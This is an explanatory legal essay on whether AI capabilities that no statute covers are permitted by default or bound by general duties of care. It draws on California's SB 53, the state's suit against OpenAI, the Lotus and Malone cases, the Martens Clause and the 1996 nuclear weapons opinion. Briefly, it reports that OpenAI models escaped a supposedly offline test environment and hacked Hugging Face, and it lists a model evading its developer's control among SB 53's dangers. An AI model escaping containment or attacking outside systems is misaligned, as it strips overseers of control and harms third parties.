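# Are AI capabilities that no specific rule covers permitted by default, or bound by general duties to avoid harm?

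## The question, and the legal terms it needs

Laws about a new technology usually come after the technology itself. Until then, courts and officials have to apply existing law. They can treat conduct as lawful unless a rule prohibits it, or they can hold people to broad duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, whether or not any rule names the conduct. Lawyers have argued over this choice for about a century, in disputes about ships, telephone taps, nuclear weapons and smoke drifting across a border. It came up again in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

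Suppose a Californian developer tests a new model and finds that, at a user's request, it can talk a large share of patients into giving up their medical treatment. California has a statute on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The act is mainly about "catastrophic risk", and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines that narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than a billion dollars of property. The model must also have done something on a short list:

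- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's list of dangers does not include persuading patients on a user's instructions. Even for listed dangers, the law requires developers to publish and report information, but not to ask permission. May the developer release this model? Does the developer decide that, or an agency, or a judge after someone has died?

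### Two answers that can both be right

One answer is *permission by default*, the position that conduct is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. For example, a person may whistle in the street because no rule bans whistling. The other answer relies on a *general principle*, a broad legal duty that applies even to conduct no specific rule names. A cyclist must take care not to hit pedestrians, even on a kind of bicycle the traffic code doesn't mention. A *specific rule* names a technology or activity and fixes what people may or may not do with it. A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a specific rule. A *gap* is a situation that no specific rule covers, as when people start riding electric scooters in a park that bans only bicycles.

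Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, classifies bodies of law by how they treat conduct that no specific rule covers. In the Lieber Institute's *Of Open and Closed Systems* (2026), he calls a system "open" if it permits whatever it does not prohibit, an idea he traces to the *Lotus* judgment on a collision at sea. A "closed" system prohibits whatever it does not permit. The modern law on going to war is closed, since the UN Charter bans force and a state that uses it must rely on an exception, such as self-defence. The law on how armies fight is largely open. Kolb argues that, strictly speaking, neither kind of system has gaps, because the default applies wherever no specific rule does.

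But the default comes last. Kolb's Lieber Institute essay is explicit that a state does not become free to act merely because no treaty rule applies. Its lawyers must first look for a customary rule, a general principle or a usable analogy, and the more of these they consult, the less freedom remains. So even someone who accepts permission by default cannot get from "no statute mentions this" to "this is lawful" in one step. (Kolb is writing about states, which start out free because they are sovereign. A company has no sovereignty, so his scheme is useful here for sorting arguments and has no authority over how a Californian court should treat a developer.)

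The two answers can also both be true, because the law can allow an activity beforehand and still hold someone responsible for it afterwards. *Before-the-fact control* is law that a person must satisfy before starting an activity, such as the requirement to pass a driving test. *After-the-fact liability* is legal responsibility for harm already done, as when a driver who knocks down a cyclist has to pay for the broken leg. Many activities are subject only to liability. In most places nobody needs a licence to light a bonfire in the garden, but a person who lights one carelessly still has to pay for the neighbour's fence. The developer in the puzzle could likewise be free to release the model without anyone's approval and still be liable a year later for having released it.

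The line between the two blurs because a court can order someone to stop, as California is asking one to do in its suit against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Neither of his claims depends on a statute written for AI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), one rests on the state's general law against unfair competition and the other on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right or safety that the public shares. The state wants civil penalties and also injunctions, which would govern OpenAI's future conduct.

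Bonta gave the general-principle answer plainly when he said California demands "innovation that follows the law — no matter the product or the company". Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that statement and the reply of an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled when these reports appeared. So far the case provides only an attorney general's view that the old law applies to the new conduct, and a judge may disagree.

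### Frontier AI, and the stages of a model's life

The models in dispute are *frontier AI*, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence. As the paper notes, the systems that meet this definition change over time. Only a handful can be at the frontier at once, and this year's frontier model will not be one for long. SB 53 instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. This threshold is easier to apply but will become outdated. The legislature evidently foresaw this, because from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

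A model passes through several stages, and a lawyer needs to know which one is at issue. In *training*, computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In *testing*, the developer or outside evaluators run the model to find out what it can do. In *internal use*, the developer uses the model for its own work, such as writing software. In *release*, the developer makes the model available outside the company, through a website or by handing over a copy. The stages overlap, because developers test models during training and continue testing them after release.

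SB 53 imposes different duties at different stages of developing and using a model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to third parties. Under the definition in the AGORA text, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Developers with revenues above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

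The stages matter because a model can cause harm before it is released. A law that required a licence only for release would not have covered the incident behind California's suit, which happened during testing in July 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The two meanings of proportionality

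People who think general principles already govern AI often appeal to *proportionality*, the requirement to balance harm against benefit. The word covers at least two legal tests that protect different people.

In the law of war, the proportionality rule protects civilians. Chatham House (2018), the London policy institute, calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial and takes it from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect when deciding, not on how many people died. In an expert report, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats incidental harm to civilians as lawful only if the attacker also took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. If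 this test were applied to AI, the developer would take the attacker's place and weigh the value of a release against the expected harm to bystanders.

In European public law, proportionality protects people and companies from the state. The Swiss master's programme MEIG divides the test into a proper purpose, adequacy, necessity and a final balancing, and notes that courts apply it to acts of the European Union and, within the scope of the EU treaties, of its member states. Suppose a European authority ordered the developer in the puzzle to withdraw its model. Protecting patients is a legitimate aim, and withdrawal would presumably serve it. Necessity is harder to show, because if blocking conversations about medical treatment would protect patients equally well, the authority has to choose the block. The court reaches the final balancing only if no milder measure would do. It then asks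 whether the gain for patients justifies the burden on the company and the model's other users.

Here the developer invokes the proportionality test and the authority has to justify itself. The same is true under the EU treaties. The Treaty on European Union, in an article that the legal scholar Alessandro Rosanò quotes, limits EU action to what is necessary for the treaties' objectives. A protocol to the treaties, discussed at a European Central Bank symposium, ECB (2021), requires drafters of EU legislation to minimise burdens and keep them commensurate with their aim. Under the provision of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) reproduces in *Article 52*, any limit on a Charter right must also be "provided for by law". Where no specific rule applies, an authority may therefore lose before proportionality is even considered, because its order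 has no legal basis. This makes European proportionality hard to use for people who want general principles to restrain developers, since it mostly restrains regulators.

The law mostly makes private companies weigh harm against benefit under other names, such as negligence and nuisance. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and American courts often decide what was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Nuisance law involves a similar comparison. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

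In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature observes that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to the negligence standard, because the care expected of a developer increases with the foreseeable danger. But the statement is a finding, and the sections that bind developers cover frameworks, reports and truthful statements. They contain no matching general duty of care.

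### Rules or principles as a way of regulating

A legislature that decides to close a gap must still choose how specific to be. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues applied this old debate about regulation to frontier AI. In their driving example, a rule forbids driving faster than 70 miles per hour, while a principle requires people to drive at a reasonable speed. For AI, a rule might require developers to evaluate every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release, and a principle might require only that frontier systems be "safe and secure".

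The choice between a rule and a principle determines who decides what safe conduct is. With a rule, policymakers decide in advance and officials check whether the company complied, whereas with a principle, the company decides first and the regulator judges the result case by case. Rules therefore give more certainty and cost less to enforce. But they also go out of date, and they encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes; Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Policymakers can write a principle before anyone knows what good practice looks like, which is a large advantage with a technology this new. But principles leave companies less sure of where they stand, give officials more room to be arbitrary, and can make it unclear who is to blame when things go wrong.

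In 2024 they recommended starting with principles and moving towards rules. For example, developers would have to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and regulators would watch closely how they did it, perhaps by working inside the companies. Before putting a system into use, a developer might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. As good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise, the requirements would become rules. Some could be rules from the start, such as those specifying which categories of information developers must report.

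The proposal rests on assumptions that it presents as open to challenge: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, safety practices are immature, developers know more than regulators, and judging a company's safety practices is easier than prescribing them. It acknowledges that if developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, the problem affects principles and rules alike, because developers could interpret a vague principle in their own favor or game a precise rule. The proposal expects regulation to move from principles to rules, but American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and later became more principle-based.

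Legislatures' responses since then have been mixed. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a 2025 code of practice gives guidance on how. This is fairly close to the proposal, while California adopted less of it. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency, much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they largely write its contents themselves. The legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so in that one respect a practice did become a rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to assess in detail how any of these laws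 affect actual risk.

A principle that a regulator administers differs from a general principle that a court applies in a lawsuit, although the two can use nearly the same words. The 2024 argument for starting with principles depends on a regulator who has access to the company's information and can correct a bad reading of "safe and secure" while the model is still in testing. A judge in a negligence case has no such ongoing access, and usually sees the developer's decision only after somebody has been hurt and has sued.

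## When the law is silent: the Lotus judgment and the Malone phone-tapping case

Judges sometimes have to decide a case about conduct that no legislature has dealt with, where neither side can cite a rule. In 1927 an international court in The Hague let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer because it found no rule against doing so. In 1979 an English judge let the police tap an antique dealer's telephone on much the same ground. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg condemned the same phone tapping because English law had not authorised it clearly enough.

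### The collision and the two starting points

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the *Boz-Kourt*, a Turkish coal ship, and cut it in two. Eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* picked up ten survivors and went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and Hassan Bey, the *Boz-Kourt*'s captain. A criminal court tried both men for manslaughter. It sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds, and gave Hassan Bey a slightly heavier sentence.

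France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for what he did aboard a French ship. The two governments agreed to let the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), settle the matter, which it did in *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). A 1923 treaty already required them to decide such questions by "the principles of international law", but did not define them.

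France argued that Turkey had to name a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction, the legal power to try the case. Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction unless some principle took it away. If there was no clear rule either way, the country that had to produce one would lose.

The court adopted Turkey's starting point, partly because of how the governments had worded their question. They had asked whether Turkey had acted against the principles of international law, "and if so, what principles". The judges took this as a request to look for a prohibition. Lord Finlay, who dissented, called that a misconception. In a passage that *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization* reproduces, he insisted that the governments had asked whether international law authorised the prosecution.

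The court also gave a reason that didn't depend on the wording. International law governs independent states, it reasoned, and the rules that bind them come from their own free will, expressed in treaties or settled custom. From this it drew its famous conclusion: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

### What the judges decided

The decision is much narrower than that sentence. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that no rule of international law gave the state whose flag a ship flies the exclusive right to prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Demons's alleged carelessness took place on a French ship and killed people on a Turkish one. The court treated the Turkish ship like Turkish territory and concluded that both countries could prosecute.

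The judges also searched legal writings, treaties and national judgments, including material that France had not relied on, rather than treating silence as enough. France had argued that, in practice, only the flag state prosecuted after collisions. The court replied that other states' restraint would prove a legal rule only if they held back because they believed the law required it. Italian and Belgian courts had in fact tried collision cases involving French and German ships, and the French and German governments had apparently not protested.

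The court also thought that, even if it accepted France's starting point, Turkey would win. France would still have had to prove that custom confined criminal law to a state's own territory, and that this custom covered collisions. So the court probably did not need its famous sentence about independence to decide the case.

The judgment reverses the default for acts inside another state's territory, where a state may not exercise its power unless some rule permits it. The court said, for example, that a warship that comes upon a collision may not send an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. Turkey was free to try Demons because he had come ashore there.

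The twelve judges split six to six, so the President, Max Huber, decided the case with his casting vote. The court was less divided about the starting point than the even split suggests. One of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only to the prosecution's link to an article of the Turkish penal code under which Turkey claimed jurisdiction over foreigners who harmed Turks abroad. Like the majority, he asked whether international law *forbade* the prosecution, and on that question the judges split roughly seven to five.

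Judge Loder, one of the five, summarised Turkey's defence as the claim that everything not prohibited is permitted, or that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established Custom". He thought this contrary to the spirit of international law and complained that his colleagues had accepted it. His summary is closer to the maxim lawyers now call the *Lotus* principle than anything the majority wrote.

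States have since reversed the result. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute after a collision on the high seas. People still argue about the maxim, however.

### Does the maxim survive?

The Lotus court reasoned that states are free to act where the law is silent because they are bound only by rules they consent to. That premise is harder to defend now. A state that never signed the treaty against torture still may not torture. New customary rules can bind states that had no part in making them. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, collects these objections and largely accepts them. He also cites three ICJ judges, Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal, who wrote in 2002 that other tendencies had significantly overtaken the old laissez-faire between states.

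But he argues that the maxim can outlive its original justification, citing the ICJ's practice as evidence. When Britain challenged the lines Norway had drawn to mark off its coastal waters, the court asked in 1951 whether any rule forbade them, rather than requiring Norway to find a rule that allowed them. In 1986 it held that only rules a sovereign state has accepted can limit how heavily it arms itself. Both camps also say the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons supports them.

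Robert Kolb gives a more practical defence in his Lieber Institute essay. States do countless things every day, he writes, and nobody could find a permissive rule for each of them.

The objection I find hardest to answer on Vöhringer's behalf would be D'Amato's, which 

*The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization* quotes D'Amato, who wrote that whenever one state claims a freedom to act, it cuts into the freedom of another. The maxim that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed applies to France as well as Turkey. If so, nobody may presume that France has to accept Turkey trying its officers, and the maxim doesn't settle the case. It works best where a state's conduct hardly affects other states, and such cases seldom reach an international court.

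The two camps differ little in practice. Vöhringer keeps the presumption but accepts that prohibitions now come from more sources than in 1927, and Kolb keeps it only as a last resort.

### The antique dealer's telephone

In 1977 the police charged James Malone, an antique dealer in Surrey, with handling stolen goods. During his trial it emerged that the investigating officer's notebook contained details of one of Malone's telephone conversations. The prosecution admitted that the Home Secretary had issued a warrant to intercept it. Malone, who was eventually acquitted, sued the Metropolitan Police Commissioner and asked the High Court to declare the tapping unlawful.

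Sir Robert Megarry dismissed the claim in February 1979, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. The United Kingdom* (1984) sets out his reasoning. He found no trespass, because Post Office staff made the recordings on the Post Office's own premises. He also held that nobody owns words sent down a telephone line, that English law had no general right of privacy, and that neither the Post Office nor an eavesdropper owed the caller a duty of confidence. The European Convention on Human Rights protected private life, but it was not then part of English law, so Malone could not enforce it in an English court.

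Malone's last argument was that telephone tapping had to be unlawful because no statute or judge-made rule had ever given anyone the power to do it. Megarry answered that if tapping broke no law, it needed no authorisation: "it can lawfully be done simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful".

This reasoning is permission by default. Megarry also thought that a 1969 statute on the Post Office had recognised the Home Secretary's warrants, and that this supported the same conclusion. He confined his decision to tapping by the Post Office, on its own premises, under a warrant, to help the police deal with crime. He expressly left open whether tapping by other people, by other means or for other purposes was lawful.

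The judge disliked the result. The case note *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)* quotes him as saying that telephone tapping "cries out for legislation". The lack of an English precedent did not trouble him much, since "there has to be a first time for everything". But although the common law might manage a broad ban on tapping, someone also had to decide when the police could tap, for how long and under whose supervision. That required new offices with defined functions, which he thought only Parliament could create.

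A court deciding a case about a new AI model would have the same difficulty. It could rule that a particular release was wrongful, but it could hardly set up an inspectorate to test later models.

The government chose not to legislate. In April 1980 the Home Secretary told Parliament that interception depended on secrecy, that a statute would let the courts inquire into it, and that ministers already controlled it strictly.

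### Why Strasbourg reached the opposite result

Megarry wrote that a system with no legal safeguards at all had little chance of satisfying the Strasbourg court. Hansard (1979) records that Merlyn Rees, then Home Secretary, told the Commons the following month that only the Convention's own institutions could rule on whether British practice complied with it, and Malone took his case to them.

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. It forbids interference "by a public authority" unless the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights held that this protection covers telephone conversations, so the police had interfered with Malone's right. The United Kingdom therefore had to show that the interference was "in accordance with the law".

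Megarry had found phone tapping lawful under English law, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of Article 8. In the passage that the case note *Malone v The United Kingdom* reproduces, the judges held that the phrase "in accordance with the law" concerns the quality of the law as well as its existence, and that the law has to be compatible with the rule of law. English law did not indicate "with reasonable clarity" how far the authorities' discretion went or how they were to use it.

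The government already had careful procedures for phone tapping. Leon Brittan, by then Home Secretary, pointed out in Hansard's *Telephone tapping* that the court had acknowledged the detailed procedures in a government White Paper, which included a time limit on every warrant and a monthly review by the minister. The problem was that, as Megarry had observed, these were administrative arrangements that the government could change at any time without warning and that no citizen could enforce. Parliament finally passed a statute on interception in 1985.

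The two courts disagreed because they asked different questions. Megarry asked which of Malone's legal rights the police had breached. He found none, so the police needed no permission. The Strasbourg judges started from a right that the Convention gave Malone, and asked what law entitled the police to interfere with it. Because Malone had this right, the law's silence counted against the police. Megarry could have reached the same result if English law had protected the privacy of telephone calls.

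Megarry asked whether any law forbade the tapping, as Turkey asked in 1926 whether international law forbade its prosecution. The Strasbourg court asked whether the law authorised the tapping, which resembles the question France wanted the court in The Hague to ask. The *Lotus* and Strasbourg judgments are nonetheless compatible, because a state can be free to act as far as other states are concerned and still need legal authority for what it does to a person. France and Turkey were arguing about what one state owes another, and they agreed that the court need not consider whether Turkish law authorised the prosecution.

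### Private liberty and public power

Countries that recognise individual liberty usually let private persons do whatever the law does not forbid, but require public authorities to have a legal basis for interfering with people's rights. The difference makes sense because daily life would hardly be possible if people needed a rule permitting each thing they did. The police, however, hold powers that nobody else has, and the people they use them on usually cannot refuse.

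Megarry overlooked the difference and gave the police the freedom that English law gives to everyone. Until 1937 the Post Office, then a government department, had reasoned the same way. It believed that any operator of telephones could listen in, so it intercepted calls for the police without a warrant.

The distinction has limits on both sides. Private persons need permission for some activities, such as driving, and a police force needs no special statute to buy stationery, because doing so interferes with nobody's rights. A public body's need for a special statute depends on whether it is interfering with a right, and how seriously.

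The developer from the first section, whose model can talk patients out of their treatment, doesn't need a statute authorising the release. Its lawyers can go through the possible wrongs one by one, as Megarry did, and if none applies, the release is lawful. But their list has to include general principles, such as the duty to take reasonable care.

Now suppose an English police force runs the same model over suspects' calls and messages to pick out people for questioning. It can't defend itself by saying that no statute mentions language models. Reading private messages interferes with an Article 8 right, so the force must identify a law that allows it and that sets reasonably clear limits. A statute on interception might authorise officers to collect the messages. Whether it also covers a model that scores every sender for suspicion would depend on its terms, and if the terms left that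 entirely to the force's discretion, they would have the defect that Strasbourg found in 1984. (The Convention doesn't bind a Californian police force, which would face the limits in American constitutional law instead.)

Both examples involve the same model and the same gap in the statutes, but the company can rely on that gap and the police can't.

Some cases fall between the two. The Post Office used a device to log the numbers a subscriber dialled so that it could check bills and investigate faults. It occasionally gave these logs to the police for serious investigations. An AI company that stores its users' conversations is in a similar position. Whether it may lawfully keep them for its own purposes does not settle whether the police may collect them.

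### From *Lotus* to a company's right to release

Someone who wants to use *Lotus* to defend the release of a frontier model would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. A state may do whatever international law does not prohibit.
2. A company has the same freedom as a state.
3. International law does not prohibit the release of a frontier model.
4. Therefore a company may release one.

The statement about states is the Lotus maxim, which goes further than the court's decision and is still disputed. Even if the maxim is true, the claim that international law does not prohibit release is mostly irrelevant, because the law of California and the United States chiefly governs a Californian company's release. The claim may be right about treaties, but treaties are only part of international law.

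The main flaw in the argument is that it gives companies the freedom of states. The court in *Lotus* reasoned that restrictions on states may not be presumed because states are independent and make the rules that bind them. This reasoning does not apply to a company, which exists because some state's law lets people create it and is bound by that state's statutes whether or not it agrees. If California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition law, for example, OpenAI's consent to that law would be irrelevant.

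A defender of release has a much better argument in private liberty than in *Lotus*. A company, like a person, may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, and this freedom doesn't depend on sovereignty. But it is weaker than the freedom the court gave to Turkey. A legislature can restrict it at any time, within constitutional limits, and courts can apply old general duties to new conduct without the company's consent. So private liberty means the developer needs no licence, but it doesn't settle whether the developer is liable for harm.

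*Lotus* is also an odd case for a developer to invoke. The private party, Demons, lost, and the court protected Turkey's freedom to put him on trial for an act of "negligence or imprudence" that began on one country's ship and killed people on another's.

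## New weapons without their own treaty: nuclear and autonomous weapons

Unlike most treaties, treaties on war include a sentence about cases they don't cover. This sentence is called the Martens Clause, and diplomats have copied it from treaty to treaty since 1899. The law of war should therefore be a good test of whether general principles can govern a technology that no specific rule covers. The International Court of Justice tried to apply such principles to nuclear weapons in 1996, and governments have been arguing in Geneva since 2013 about weapons that select their own targets.

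### A compromise from 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates drafting the laws of war on land could not agree on military occupation. According to a 2018 report on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, the great powers wanted a treaty to define what an occupying army could do, while smaller states thought the proposed provisions protected civilians too little. The ICRC casebook describes the dispute as one about fighters whom the treaty would not treat as prisoners of war.

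Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, broke the deadlock with a sentence for the preamble. Under it, until states agreed on "a more complete code", people in situations the treaty left out would keep the protection of international law, as derived from established usage, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. A civilian who took up arms against an occupier without being covered by any article could at least appeal to that protection.

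The words "until a more complete code" make the clause sound temporary. Emily Crawford, in *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause*, asks whether it was ever more than a diplomatic stopgap, since states have arguably written the fuller code by now. But states have kept repeating the clause. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which expanded the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians, includes it in its first article. Under that article, in cases that no treaty covers, civilians and combatants "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international law" that come from established custom, from humanity and from "the dictates of public conscience". Most treaties banning weapons since 1925 also contain a version of the clause, usually in the preamble.

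### What the clause adds when the treaties are silent

Lawyers still disagree about what the Martens Clause does. Paulina Rob, a doctoral researcher in Cologne, sorts their views in *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, published in Articles of War. The differences matter to anyone advising a government on a weapon that no treaty mentions, such as a small drone that searches for targets by itself.

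On the narrowest view, the clause only stops a lawyer from treating a treaty's silence as permission. Rob cites the international lawyers Schwarzenberger and Abi-Saab for this view. The ICRC's commentary on the 1977 protocol, in a passage Human Rights Watch quotes, also gives this as a reason for including the clause, since no code is ever complete and nobody should assume that whatever the treaties leave out is allowed. The drone's owner would still have to look for a customary rule, and if there were none, most versions of this view would offer no further guidance. Rob describes a stronger version, a reversed Lotus maxim, on which a gap in custom doesn't prove freedom to act either, but that version still needs an account of what fills the gap.

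Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, used the clause to interpret unclear rules. When a rule's meaning is in doubt, he thought lawyers should choose the meaning that fits humanity and the public conscience. Rob lists Theodor Meron and Crawford as sources for this approach. For example, an attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, but two lawyers might disagree about whether that includes keeping a person able to call the drone back. Cassese's approach would favour the lawyer who says it does. This approach works only where there is already a rule to interpret.

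Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen went furthest in his dissent from the 1996 opinion. Rob reads him as treating humanity and public conscience as a source of law in their own right, alongside custom. On that reading, the drone could be illegal even if it broke no treaty or customary rule. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg had earlier given this view some support, saying that the clause turns the laws of humanity into a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions do not cover.

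Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow view makes two thirds of the clause redundant. If humanity and public conscience are just parts of custom, the clause didn't need to mention them, and lawyers are supposed to give every term in a treaty some meaning. This seems right as a point about the text. Rob's practical objection to the wider views is that people who treat the clause as a rule of its own seldom say what the rule is. Either it repeats existing prohibitions, or it supplies abstract principles from which someone must infer an unknown number of new ones.

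Robert Kolb takes a middle position. In his Lieber Institute essay, he writes that "Martens has not killed Lotus", at least in the law on how armies fight, meaning that weapons are still permitted by default but must pass one more check. A commander's lawyer first asks whether any rule prohibits the weapon. If none does, the lawyer must still ask whether using it offends basic requirements of humanity. The weapon is permitted only if it does not. Kolb admits that this second check is open-ended.

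### The search for a rule on nuclear weapons

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law "permitted" the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court's answer would be an advisory opinion, which does not bind states.

States reopened the Lotus argument over the word "permitted". Some complained that it wrongly implied they needed authorisation, when they were free to use nuclear weapons unless somebody could show a prohibition. Others replied that the Lotus passages had doubtful standing in modern law and didn't suit a case like this. The International Court of Justice (1996) did not choose between these views. The nuclear-weapon states taking part had accepted, or at least not disputed, that international law limited them, particularly humanitarian law, which protects people in war. The court therefore concluded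 that the starting point and the resulting burden of proof made no real difference.

The Court then looked for a specific rule authorising or prohibiting nuclear weapons. It found none that authorised them, but added that weapons need no authorisation, because they become illegal only when states prohibit them. On this reasoning, weapons as such are in effect permitted by default.

Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that old bans on poison and asphyxiating gas applied to them, since radiation poisons people. The court answered that states had always understood those bans to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had never applied them to nuclear weapons. States had outlawed biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 through separate treaties. Other treaties restricted the testing, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons, and some kept whole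 regions free of them. The court thought these might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one. Several nuclear powers had reserved the right to reconsider their commitments when they signed up to the treaty for Latin America, and no party to the treaty objected.

The court found no specific ban in customary law either. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the nuclear powers said this was because the need had fortunately never arisen, and they openly planned to use the weapons if it did. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. The court also treated the first of those resolutions, passed in 1961, as evidence against a specific customary ban, because it derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general rules. If a specific ban had existed, the court reasoned, the Assembly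 could simply have cited it.

### Old principles, new weapons

The court found no specific rule, so it turned to general principles and identified two as cardinal. The first, *distinction*, forbids states to target civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. The second forbids weapons that cause soldiers *unnecessary suffering*, meaning more harm than is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim. The court also mentioned the Martens Clause, which it called an effective means of dealing with fast-changing military technology.

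The principles of humanitarian law date from the nineteenth century, before anyone had imagined nuclear weapons. The negotiators of the Geneva Conventions and the 1977 protocol left these weapons aside, and a few writers and states concluded that the old law didn't cover them. The court rejected this view and held that humanitarian law covers every weapon, including "those of the future". It also refused to draw any legal conclusion from the fact that the 1970s negotiators had not dealt with certain weapons.

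Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all told the court that the law of war governed nuclear weapons. Judge Stephen Schwebel, an American who thought some uses could be lawful, agreed. In the part of his dissent published by LASG, a disarmament group, he wrote that exempting later inventions would "vitiate" humanitarian law, and that the Martens Clause implies that the law covers them. The court's finding that the law of war applies to nuclear weapons is the one that matters most outside the nuclear field, because it refutes the argument that a technology is exempt from a general duty just because it is new. But the nuclear powers' concession made that finding easier to reach, and a court would have more to explain if a party contested the point.

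The fourteen judges voted as follows.

| Question | Vote |
|---|---|
| Should the court answer the General Assembly? | Yes, 13 to 1 |
| Does international law specifically authorise nuclear weapons? | No, unanimous |
| Does it contain a comprehensive and universal ban on them as such? | No, 11 to 3 |
| Is nuclear force unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence? | Yes, unanimous |
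| Must any threat or use comply with humanitarian law? | Yes, unanimous |
| Is threat or use generally unlawful, with extreme self-defence left undecided? | Yes, 7 to 7, on the President's casting vote |
| Must states negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude those negotiations? | Yes, unanimous |

In the finding that split the judges evenly, the court concluded that using nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether using them would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

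### Why the principles did not settle the matter

All fourteen judges agreed that humanitarian law applied, but they couldn't say what it required in the hardest case, partly because the facts were disputed. The United Kingdom argued that civilian deaths would depend on the circumstances, and that a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a thinly populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. Opponents answered that blast, heat and radiation spread beyond any target, so no one could ever use a nuclear weapon in a way that distinguished between soldiers and civilians.

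The court had been warned that this question would be difficult, and had said early on that it would not write "scenarios" or study different types of weapon. It could not endorse either side. No state defending limited use had said precisely when such use would be justified, or shown that a small strike would not escalate into a large one. The court thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the principle of distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering, but it did not have enough basis to conclude with certainty that every use would break these rules.

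The principles also conflicted with a state's right to defend itself, which the court felt unable to ignore when the state's survival is at stake. According to the United Nations' summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer wrote in a separate opinion that humanitarian law and self-defence were principles of equal rank, so a complete ban would have let one override the other. He would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort, within an extremely narrow margin and subject to proportionality.

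In the Lotus case, the choice of starting point, permission or prohibition, decided which side would lose if the court found no rule. In 1996 the judges treated that choice as unimportant because everyone accepted that humanitarian law applied. The choice became important again when humanitarian law gave no clear result, and the opinion does not settle who must bear that uncertainty.

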